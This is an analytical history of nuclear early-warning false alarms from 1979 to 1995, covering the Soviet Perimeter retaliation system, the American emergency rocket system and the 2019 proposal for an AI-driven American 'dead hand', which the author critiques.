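Both false alarms began with efforts to make the system more reliable. One came from testing new computers, and the other from checking that the lines were open. After 3 June, engineers installed a program to catch the error, but it missed the next one. The search for the fault set off the second alert. The Pentagon's duty officer had called a threat assessment conference on 3 June partly to end the incident, by making sure that everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedure, however, such a conference was also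 a signal for the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

Another safety gain had made the bombers more sensitive to false alarms. The United States kept armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 it kept them on the ground, where they could not crash with their weapons as bombers had in Spain and Greenland. Bombers on the ground needed warning to escape an attack. Brown (1980) acknowledged in *False Missile Alerts* that crews therefore had to respond to any warning, "however unlikely" it turned out to be.

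The GAO's findings also fit Sagan's emphasis on organisations. Its reviewers attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. They judged the November and June failures preventable, but thought that sensors could again mistake harmless objects for missiles, because no system could cover every exception. The new computer system, with 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, was five years late. The GAO blamed the delay on fragmented management and on an order to use standard military computers that did not suit NORAD's work. NORAD had put off 49 of its missile-warning requirements because it lacked capacity. Hart and Goldwater put more of the blame on federal purchasing rules, but the GAO found no evidence that these had caused either the delays or the alarms.

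Both theories allow for officers catching most errors, so their catching these does not decide between the two. Events after the repairs are more revealing. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that false events had not stopped, and that NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those of other commands. Blair, writing in the early 1990s, agreed that failures had continued, but said that none since 1980 had triggered alert measures. Perrow's theory therefore better predicted that faults would recur, while high-reliability theory better predicted that people would contain them.

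Neither episode tested the system at its weakest, though. The simulated attack in November was coherent but sensor data contradicted it, and the numbers in June made no sense. Sagan asked what would have happened if Soviet missile tests had coincided with one of these alarms, so that the sensors were reporting real launches. The senators' figures allow a rough estimate of how likely such an overlap was. Officers dealt with 69 possible threats in the 182 days to the end of June 1980. If these came at random, the chance of one beginning during a given half-hour alarm was a little under 1%. Most would have been explained quickly, but finding an explanation is harder while a computer is reporting false missiles.

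The American safeguards also could not control how an alert looked from Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign, and Washington sent a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought it unreasonable to fault the Soviets for worrying, and saw "complacency" about false alerts on the American side. In June, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Tensions were much higher when the Soviets had their own false alarm in 1983.

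### Inferring risk from near-misses

No false alarm has ended in a launch, but how much this proves about the risk depends almost entirely on which events count as chances for a launch. If the four threat assessment conferences count as four trials, the absence of a launch shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of one was below 53% each time. If all 147 possible threats count as trials, the limit falls to 2%. If the routine conferences count too, it falls below 0.1%.

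Counting the years without an accidental launch does not help much in estimating the risk either. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. No country has launched on a false alarm in the 66 years since. That clean record would have had about an even chance if the yearly risk had been 1 in 100 throughout, and would have been almost certain if the risk had been 1 in 10,000. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, although the higher figure is a hundred times as large.

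Near-misses are useful mainly as evidence of how errors arise and which barriers stop them. Peter Huessy, a defence analyst writing for Warrior Maven, thinks talk of a near-miss is greatly exaggerated, because nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater also denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. They have a strong case, since a launch would have required a presidential order and the sensor data did not support one.

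But a count of conferences can miss warnings that took other routes to the president. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defence secretary, recounted a story he had heard from Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom rang Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979. Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits their timing better because that day's alarm began at 2:26 a.m. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, a false warning almost reached the president without a missile attack conference.

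Brown secretly told Carter on 7 June that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", but a week later, in notes for answering questions about the alarms, he wrote that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action. The absence of mistaken launches also doesn't measure the opposite risk, that a real attack would be mishandled. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether officers still hunting for the source of bad data could have handled a real attack that came right after it.

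Odom thought that the force relied too heavily on warning. In the autumn of 1979 he argued against launching missiles on electronic warning, which he considered "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive (2019). After the June alarms, he called in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* for an outside inquiry and for a command system that could survive a very large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing". With such a system, a bad chip could still send crews running to their aircraft, but the president could wait to find out whether the missiles were real before deciding how to respond.

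## Soviet and Russian warning in 1983 and 1995

The American officers of 1979 and 1980 could check their screens against working satellites and radars. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a harder case on 26 September 1983, because his false warning came from the satellites. He was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker south of Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites over the United States. His job was to report any missile attack to the country's leaders.

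The satellites had only that year begun to cover all the American missile fields. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the US government declassified in 2015, radars on the Soviet border could give about 13 minutes' warning of land-based missiles. Satellites and new long-range radars raised that to about 30. Soviet leaders badly wanted the extra time. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. (The Soviets overestimated the missile's range, and it could not in fact have reached Moscow from there.)

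### Five missiles

The alarms went off just after midnight. The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), which draws on an interview with Petrov, describes a pulsing red button and the word "Start". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the word is "launch", on a large red screen. The wording probably differs because of translation. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov told the BBC that he sat still for a few seconds, and that no rule limited how long he could think.

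He reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons. He expected the United States to open a war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite technology, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The lack of radar confirmation was the weakest of these reasons. The radars could detect missiles only in the last 13 minutes or so of a half-hour flight, so their screens would have been blank for the first 17 minutes even in a real attack. The small number of missiles was better evidence, because five could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to retaliate. But that argument holds only if the enemy attacks in the expected way, and in 1995 Russian officers worried about a single missile.

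An officer who thinks an attack is as likely as a malfunction, and reports a malfunction, accepts a large risk of a false negative. The radars limited the damage a false negative could do. If the missiles had been real, Soviet leaders would have lost up to 17 minutes of warning but would still have had the last 13. Petrov's estimate of the chance of an attack was also probably too high, given how rare attacks are.

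The most likely cause of the 1983 false alarm was sunlight reflected off high clouds. A technical analysis on armscontrol.ru, a Russian arms control site, traces the alarm to the satellite Cosmos 1382, though it presents the explanation as informed speculation. To prevent false alarms, the designers had the satellite view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that the air would absorb much of the reflected sunlight before it reached the sensor. But near the autumn equinox, that angle also allowed the sun, the missile fields and the satellite to line up so that high clouds, which normally scatter sunlight in all directions, could act as mirrors. Light reflected from that height also passed through less air, so less of it was absorbed.

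If the same alignment of sun and cloud produced all five detections, they were also hardly better evidence than one. The stronger wording on the screen would have been justified if false detections happened independently, each with a chance of one in a thousand, because five in a row would then have been almost impossible.

### What Petrov averted

Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The BBC says Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) calls the incident "all but disastrous". Both judgements hold only if Soviet leaders would have believed the warning.

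Sceptics reply that Petrov was one of several checks, and that higher command posts and the ground radars would have exposed the mistake. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear detonations on Russian territory. Podvig was discussing the 1995 alarm, but if the same procedure applied in 1983, a warning of five missiles would not have been enough to start a war.

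The timing also supports the sceptics, because Soviet leaders could have waited for the radars, a second kind of sensor, and still had the option of launching under attack. They would have had about 13 minutes left. In Soviet exercises some missiles left their silos within three minutes of the order, so the leaders would have had about ten minutes to decide. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought they would have no more than ten minutes in most circumstances anyway.

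Other evidence makes the outcome less certain. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), which drew on interviews with former Soviet officials, found extensive preparations for launching on warning as well as for retaliating after an attack. With so little time, probably only the general secretary, Yuri Andropov, and the defence minister could have ordered a launch, and Andropov's kidneys failed late that September. His illness might have delayed a mistaken launch, but it might also have impaired his judgement. Petrov most likely removed a small chance of catastrophe.

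### "Launch" or "flash"

The satellite had detected a flash of infrared light. Calling the flash a launch was an inference, and calling it a "missile strike" was a bigger one. Horowitz and colleagues argue that displaying the word "flash" would have made automation bias less likely, because Petrov would have seen what the sensor had measured and interpreted it himself. If the sunlight explanation is right, "flash" would have correctly described what the system wrongly reported as a launch.

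The "highest" reliability rating had a similar weakness. A computer can rate how closely a signal matches what its designers expected a rocket to look like. The rating cannot account for an error they did not anticipate, such as clouds reflecting sunlight, so it can be highest even when the warning is wrong.

Looking directly at the sensor data had exposed the American errors of 1979 and 1980. It would have helped Petrov less in 1983, because the sensors had detected real light, but it would at least have shown him what he needed to explain.

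Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that such a display has a drawback, because the officer must also interpret the data. In a real attack, that step uses up warning time, and an officer who sees only flashes may hesitate too long. One compromise would be to show the measurement and the computer's conclusion separately, alongside facts that help the officer judge whether the warning is real, such as the position of the sun. This would keep much of the speed, although a frightened officer might still look only at the conclusion.

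### VRYAN, a computer model of the balance of power

Soviet leaders also wanted much earlier warning, before the United States had decided to attack. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model for this purpose in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. Its name, VRYAN, was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike first if it ever gained decisive overall superiority, so they tried to measure how close it was to gaining it.

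The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the model in some detail. It contained 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed in new figures. The state planning agency contributed secret data on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale:

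| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The results reportedly went to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage of the review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of that point. However, the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made such plans based on VRYAN, and the model was apparently not tied to military operations.

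The score may have been roughly right about Soviet weakness. American simulations that imitated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The assumption about intentions was weaker, because a ratio of national power does not show whether an American president wants a war.

The KGB used its spies to look for evidence of intentions. In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), which published his speeches, calls the resulting campaign Operation RYaN. In February 1983 Moscow sent KGB stations abroad a list of 20 tasks. Some made sense, such as watching missile depots. Others relied on very poor indicators, such as the amount of blood in blood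 banks and the activities of church leaders. Moscow also asked for news of slaughterhouses, post offices and the movement of rare paintings. Stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

At the London station, none of the political officers working on these tasks believed an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers sent reports anyway. One described a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on the list, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting. Another, about a cruise missile exercise, came from a British newspaper but reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Because the cables included little context and no specific sources, readers in Moscow could not tell how weak the evidence was. The President's Foreign Intelligence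 Advisory Board described a cycle in which the leaders' anxiety led to more reports, which increased their anxiety.

Trivial reports can add up to an alarm. Suppose that each of 50 observations is only 10% more likely if the enemy is preparing to attack than if it is not. An analyst who treats them as independent will multiply the odds of an attack by about 117 (1.1^50). If the reports exist only because headquarters asked for them, all 50 together may provide no evidence of an attack.

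Horowitz and colleagues argue that VRYAN's assessments drove this cycle, because officers supplied information that fitted their leaders' fears. They add that the leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, may have found a numerical result especially credible. The evidence that the spies contributed to the cycle is much better than the evidence that the computer did. Innocuous reports did enter the database, but the board did not have the individual data items, so it is unknown how much a story about blood donors could change the score. The board also concluded that the extent of VRYAN's influence on the Politburo was "not clear".

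### Able Archer 83

In February 1983, Moscow issued instructions warning that NATO might disguise an attack as an exercise. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year, NATO tested new procedures and moved imaginary forces through every stage of alert, up to the highest. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

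The Soviet reaction went far beyond those of earlier years. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet commanders suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Moscow told its intelligence stations in Western Europe to check for signs of an impending nuclear attack. The alert was apparently over by 11 November.

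VRYAN seems to have played an indirect part in this. The declassified review does not link the alert to the computer's score. But the intelligence campaign had prepared officers to see an exercise as possible cover for an attack, and the London station took Moscow's November telegram as a sign of the same concern.

American analysts disagreed about what the reaction meant. In December 1983 a CIA analysis, later published by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'". Two intelligence estimates in 1984 firmly denied that Soviet leaders saw a real danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called those estimates overconfident. It had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". Looking at 1983 as a whole, a CIA historical study (1997) judged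 the fears of war exaggerated, because the superpowers were not facing each other anywhere in a crisis likely to become a full-scale nuclear war.

Historians have not settled the matter either. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015) describes the declassified review as one of the most worrying documents on the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. Sceptics have called the episode a "non crisis" and a "war scare that wasn't". The National Security Archive rejects both labels but accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. In an interview it published, Viktor Yesin, who was serving in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit and others went on combat alert but that he never came close to launching.

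Sceptics can point out that American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilisation by the Soviet Union and its allies. The board questioned whether it would have detected one, which may be fair but is hard to test. The Soviets' attempts to hide many of their measures are better evidence that the fear was real, because a show of alarm meant to influence the West would have been easy to see. However, secrecy is consistent both with preparing to strike first and with taking precautions against a strike. The evidence therefore supports real fear among some leaders and a limited alert, but not a decision to attack.

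The board objected most to how analysts had reached their conclusion. It wanted them to estimate how likely each explanation was and, separately, how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. If an analyst in 1984 had seen only a 20% chance that the Soviet fear was genuine, dismissing it would still have been reckless, because another provocative exercise could then have led to war, while treating a bluff as real fear would have done little harm.

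During Able Archer, the officers in charge did nothing when they saw evidence that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. The board thought they had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". If they had raised their own alert, Soviet intelligence would have found what Moscow had told it to look for.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, off the north-west coast of Norway, to study the northern lights. It reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to the US European Command. Its path looked to Russian radar operators like that of a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. The Russian military had been studying the possibility that a single high-altitude nuclear explosion could blind its radars just before a larger attack.

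The scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia. According to one Russian account collected by Russia Matters, the notice gave the launch site but not the time, which depended on the weather. The notice never reached the radar crews. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the warning computers classed the rocket as a combat missile and that the alert reached the president's "nuclear briefcase", which connects him to his commanders. Within minutes, officers established that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alert ended. Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's flight with his generals. Sokov reported that the alert did not reach the crews at the missile bases, whereas EUCOM states that Russia put nuclear forces on alert.

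Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig rated it three out of ten. He told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, and that officials may well have staged the scene with the briefcase the next day. They had reason to, because the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military power, and the forces that ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by the missile forces. These motives make Yeltsin's announcement weak evidence of how high the alarm went, though they do not prove that anyone staged the scene.

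The sensors had tracked a real rocket, as in March 1980, when Soviet missiles flew from the Kuril Islands. A message passed on to the operators would probably have prevented the alarm, but more sensitive radars would not have. Podvig's main reason for calm was again that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil before retaliating. That protects against false alarms, but the first explosions might kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. Soviet engineers designed Perimeter to solve this problem.

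## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation without the leadership

Perimeter is a system for ordering a nuclear counter-attack after an enemy strike has killed the leaders in Moscow or cut them off from their forces. Soviet engineers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s. Writers often call it Dead Hand, but some specialists reserve that name for a fully automatic version. Former Soviet officials disagree about whether that version ever existed.

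Soviet leaders feared decapitation, a strike meant to kill them before they could respond. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote the arms race history *The Dead Hand*, attributed this fear partly to Presidential Directive 59, which Carter signed in 1980. The directive made the Soviet leadership a target, and American officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. The directive may have added urgency to Perimeter, but it cannot have started the project, because Vitalii Kataev, a former arms adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines that design work had begun in the mid-1960s.

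### How an order would reach the missiles

In peacetime, Soviet equipment could not physically carry out a launch order. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), leaders who received a warning could change this by sending a preliminary command. This command opened the communication channels without launching anything, and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.

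Hoffman described the post as a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow, with three or four duty officers inside. They had to check three things:

1. whether the leadership had switched the system on;
2. whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders;
3. whether seismic and other sensors showed nuclear explosions.

If the answer to all three was yes, the officers could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters. As these rockets flew over the country, they would send the launch order to the nuclear missiles without going through the missile crews.

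The Soviet Union tested this chain on 13 November 1984. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The station sent an order to a command rocket at a test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which took off towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, which looked like a routine test. The system went on combat duty in 1985, according to the West Hawaii Today (2012) obituary of Valery Yarynich, the colonel responsible for making it work.

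### Whether a machine could give the order

Witnesses broadly agree that the command rockets existed and that someone had to switch the system on. They disagree about whether officers in the bunker then made the launch decision or sensors could fire the rockets automatically.

Much of the testimony comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, gave his version in a Russian newspaper, and the blog Russian Defense Policy summarises it in English in the post *Kavkaz, Perimeter, and 'Dead Hand'*.

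| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Rocket forces general responsible for control systems | An automatic system was in place in 1992, but switched off outside a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Central Committee adviser | Automatic triggers were in service |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | His team designed the trigger, but the military leadership rejected it |
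| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff strategist | The Soviets considered automatic triggers too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work |
| Valery Yarynich | Communications officer who worked on Perimeter | Officers in the bunker would decide (as Hoffman reports it) |
| Mikhail Timoshenko | Retired colonel | The system assessed the situation and decided by itself |

Korobushin's testimony deserves weight because few people were better placed to know. He said that nobody would need to push a button, even if an attack had destroyed every command centre. But he had a motive to exaggerate, because he was answering a question about Directive 59 and wanted to show that it "would have been futile". Surikov said Korobushin was the adviser who had persuaded Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, to reject the trigger.

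Kataev's detailed account is weaker support for Korobushin's than it appears, because Kataev had taken part in Korobushin's interview six months earlier. The supporters of the automatic version also describe different machines. Kataev put sensors and a trigger at each command rocket and mentioned no check for lost contact with the leaders. Blair described one central station that checked for explosions and a break in communications, with a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". This team seems only to operate the equipment, unlike the officers in Hoffman's account, who decide whether to launch.

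The 1984 test cannot resolve the dispute, because the step in question comes before the command rocket takes off. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, argued that Blair had confused two kinds of automation. Missiles could leave their silos without action by the local crews, but that is little evidence that a machine could decide to launch them.

The best evidence is a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Belyakov wanted the system and was writing for colleagues, so he had no reason to hide its existence. His complaint would make little sense if automatic triggers had been working since the late 1970s, as Hines's sources maintained. It also fits Surikov's story, since Akhromeev became chief of the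 General Staff in September 1984.

The document does not rule out that engineers built the trigger between 1985 and 1992. Hines concluded that it had probably reached the design stage and possibly the prototype stage, but that it was unclear whether it was ever fully deployed. Podvig says more firmly that the command system never operated in a fully automatic mode. Perimeter therefore most probably kept a human in the loop, though Podvig acknowledges that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

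Perimeter's present state is just as uncertain. Timoshenko wrote that Russia took it off combat duty in June 1995, under American pressure. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said in an interview, probably in 2018, that it was working and had been improved. Both could be right if Russia retired the command rockets in silos and kept the mobile ones, which Blair had described in 1993. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, another post on Russian Defense Policy, notes that Yesin did not mention sensors or explain how anyone would activate the system, so his statement does not help settle the dispute about automation.

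### Whether it made leaders more patient

Perimeter served the always requirement, and its defenders can argue that it served the never requirement too. A leader who expects to die before giving an order has a reason to give it early, on a warning that may be false. With Perimeter, the leader could send the preliminary command and wait. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and the officers in the bunker would have no grounds to act. Hoffman described the system as a way for the leader to hand off the decision instead of having to make it in six to ten minutes.

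This argument also explains how Perimeter could be useful while it was secret, since only Soviet leaders had to know about it to be reassured. Yarynich told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it. He was right about deterrence, and Belyakov's proposal did include notifying the adversary. Still, secrecy may have helped, since Hoffman suspected that the Soviets kept quiet for fear that the Americans would target the system.

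This reassurance was limited because Perimeter could protect the order to retaliate but not the missiles. Yesin pointed out that by the time the system came into use, "we will already have few means remaining". A leader worried about losing the silos would still feel pressure to launch first or on warning.

Sources disagree about how strong that pressure was. Podvig thinks it was weak, because Soviet planners needed to hit relatively few targets. In one document, they assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But Surikov told Hines and colleagues that leaders who understood the systems did not believe they could ride out an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first. Korobushin's account also suggests that the force was short of time. He said that his main objective had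 been a system able to launch as soon as it detected enemy launches, and that an order could reach every launch site in 13 seconds.

Yesin's interview also raises a problem for the theory. He said that Perimeter was working, but argued that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive attack if the United States put missiles in Europe. Evidently Yesin, a very well-informed general, did not find the system reassuring enough to wait. No leader is known to have held back because of Perimeter, and Petrov's false alarm cannot be an example because it came two years before the system entered service. The argument is sound as far as the fear of decapitation goes, but it rests on reasoning about incentives and not on any observed decision.

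### What the sensors and the officers could get wrong

Waiting for explosions protects against most of the errors in the earlier cases, because neither a simulated attack nor sunlight on clouds shakes the ground or produces radiation. The designs that Surikov and Kataev described used several kinds of sensor, so an earthquake alone should not have looked like a nuclear strike. When Hines asked General Korobushin about earthquakes, however, he replied only that the system was off and that leaders would activate it during a crisis. Keeping it off shortens the time in which an error could matter, but does not make the sensors more accurate once the system is on, which is when Blair thought the risk of an accident clearly rose.

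A real explosion that was not an attack would be harder to recognise. A Soviet warhead that blew up by accident would produce the same light, shock and radiation as an American one, so sensors could be used to count explosions but not to determine their cause. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single detonation, because they would have presumed it was an accident.

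Loss of contact is also poor evidence that the leaders are dead. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, told Hines that only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Perimeter's designers could reduce the risk of a false conclusion by monitoring many separate channels. Even then, the officers in the bunker could not tell whether the leaders had died or had survived but lost their links. Surviving leaders might have decided not to retaliate, or might be trying to arrange a ceasefire.

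Requiring both explosions and silence works like the two-person rule, and it also depends on the two checks being independent. Suppose that in a dangerous week there is a 1% chance of an accidental explosion and a 1% chance that all the links fail. If the two are unrelated, both would happen in one such week in 10,000. But an explosion near Moscow could itself cut the links. If it did so half the time, both would happen in about one such week in 200.

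The officers were meant to catch such mistakes. Hoffman called them a "human firewall", which the Soviets added because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. This made retaliation somewhat less certain, since it would fail if the officers died or refused. But the officers in the globe would have had much less information than Petrov, who could judge his warning partly by asking whether an American attack would look like that. With the links cut, they might not know who had attacked, what had led to the war or whether it was already over. They would also know that the leadership had thought the danger serious enough to switch the system on, and could easily treat three satisfied conditions as an order.

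According to Podvig, one of the designers' stated targets was to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target does not cover a launch that was authorised but mistaken. If all three conditions appeared to hold, officers would have had authority to launch, even if the leaders were alive and the explosion was an accident.

### The American rockets

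The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. The Emergency Rocket Communications System made its first successful test flight in May 1962, according to Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System*. Strategic Air Command ran it from three temporary sites in Nebraska from 1963. In late 1967 it moved to ten Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried transmitters instead of warheads, and it stayed in service until 1991.

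The U.S. Emergency Rocket Communications System was designed to get an order through after an attack had destroyed command posts on the ground and in the air. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* describes two powerful radio transmitters on each rocket, which broadcast a pre-recorded attack order to bombers in flight and to forces on the ground. The rockets did not detect explosions or check whether the president was alive, and they could send only an order that someone with authority had already given.

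Blair pointed out that predelegation allowed American commanders to order retaliation in much the same circumstances as the officers in Perimeter's bunker, when they had lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on their country's soil. He called this the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry". The conditions are comparable, but a senior commander with a staff and several sources of information would be better able to notice that something was wrong than a few duty officers underground. However, such a commander could also act on a mistaken judgement at any time the conditions seemed to hold, whereas Perimeter's officers could act only if the leadership had switched the system on.

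### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American system based on AI. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between the first sign of an attack and the first explosion, and that a president might soon have too little time to understand a warning, choose a response and send the order. Their system would detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the forces, using responses settled in advance. They restated the case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), after the Russian and Chinese arsenals had grown further.

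Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan quickly rejected the proposal in 2019, though he ran the Pentagon's AI centre and favoured using AI in most other military work. Luke O'Brien's reply, *Whither Skynet?* (2019), also argued against an American dead hand.

Lowther and McGiffin are right that warning time matters and that a surviving submarine is of little use without a valid order, but these are separate problems. Faster missiles threaten silos, airfields and command posts, but they do not help an attacker find submarines at sea. If the leaders are dead and the submarines are safe, retaliation can wait for hours while a surviving successor or commander takes charge. Better radio links and clear rules of succession would help that person send a valid order, and neither requires a machine to decide whether to retaliate.

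A machine's speed helps only if it acts before the warheads land. It would then have to rely on the warning sensors and computers that produced the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and it would give up Perimeter's main safeguard, which is to wait for explosions. Even if a president decides beforehand how to answer an attack of 200 missiles, the system must still determine whether 200 missiles are really coming. If it does this by machine learning, its developers have no real nuclear attack on which to train it. The proposal is therefore riskier than the Soviet system it is modelled on, even if modern AI is far better than a 1980s computer at telling a missile from a reflection.

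### Do insecure arsenals invite riskier automation?

Horowitz and colleagues hypothesize that states which doubt their second-strike capability will accept riskier automation, and Perimeter is the main historical support for this. Kalashnikov calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles, while the rocket forces' research institute put the figure at 10%. The Soviets could also rely less on submarines than the Americans could. General Makhmut Gareev told Hines that in the 1960s the links to Soviet submarines were too likely to be damaged for planners to rely on them for retaliation.

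Podvig presents evidence on the other side. He writes that in the 1970s the Soviet Union was fairly confident that many of its land-based missiles would survive, because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy them. But he adds the condition that the command system could still transmit launch orders, and this was the system Kalashnikov was criticising. The two accounts are therefore closer than they look. Together they suggest the narrower hypothesis that doubts about the chain of command, more than doubts about the weapons, make automation attractive.

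Even in this form, the hypothesis has only partial support. If Surikov and Danilevich are right, Soviet leaders refused to automate the launch decision even though they badly feared decapitation. The United States had a more secure force but also arranged for retaliation without its president, by giving authority to people. Lowther and McGiffin made their proposal in the United States, which has one of the world's most secure second-strike forces, although the government has not adopted it.

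North Korea is a more recent example. It has a small arsenal, and its leadership is an obvious target. Its 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether "automatic" means launch by a machine or by an officer with standing orders, and witnesses to Perimeter have left the same question open.

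## An experiment on threats of automatic launch

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, but a government could instead announce that it had handed the launch decision to a machine, to frighten an opponent into giving way. Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that states might automate launch, or merely threaten to, because they thought it would help them coerce others. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a scenario in which a state invades its neighbour, then uses an automated nuclear threat to keep the neighbour's allies out.

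### Why a leader might want less control

Carrying out a threat against a nuclear-armed opponent would invite a devastating reply, so the opponent may conclude that the leader who made the threat will choose not to act on it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that some Frenchmen doubted they would defend France.

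Schelling's remedy was to remove the choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an advancing enemy has to plan for a fight whatever the army would prefer. The enemy then decides whether to start a clash. Schelling argued that a government would not be crazy to bind itself to carry out a terrible threat, as long as the other side understood the arrangement and could control its own actions. If the threat worked, the government would never have to carry it out.

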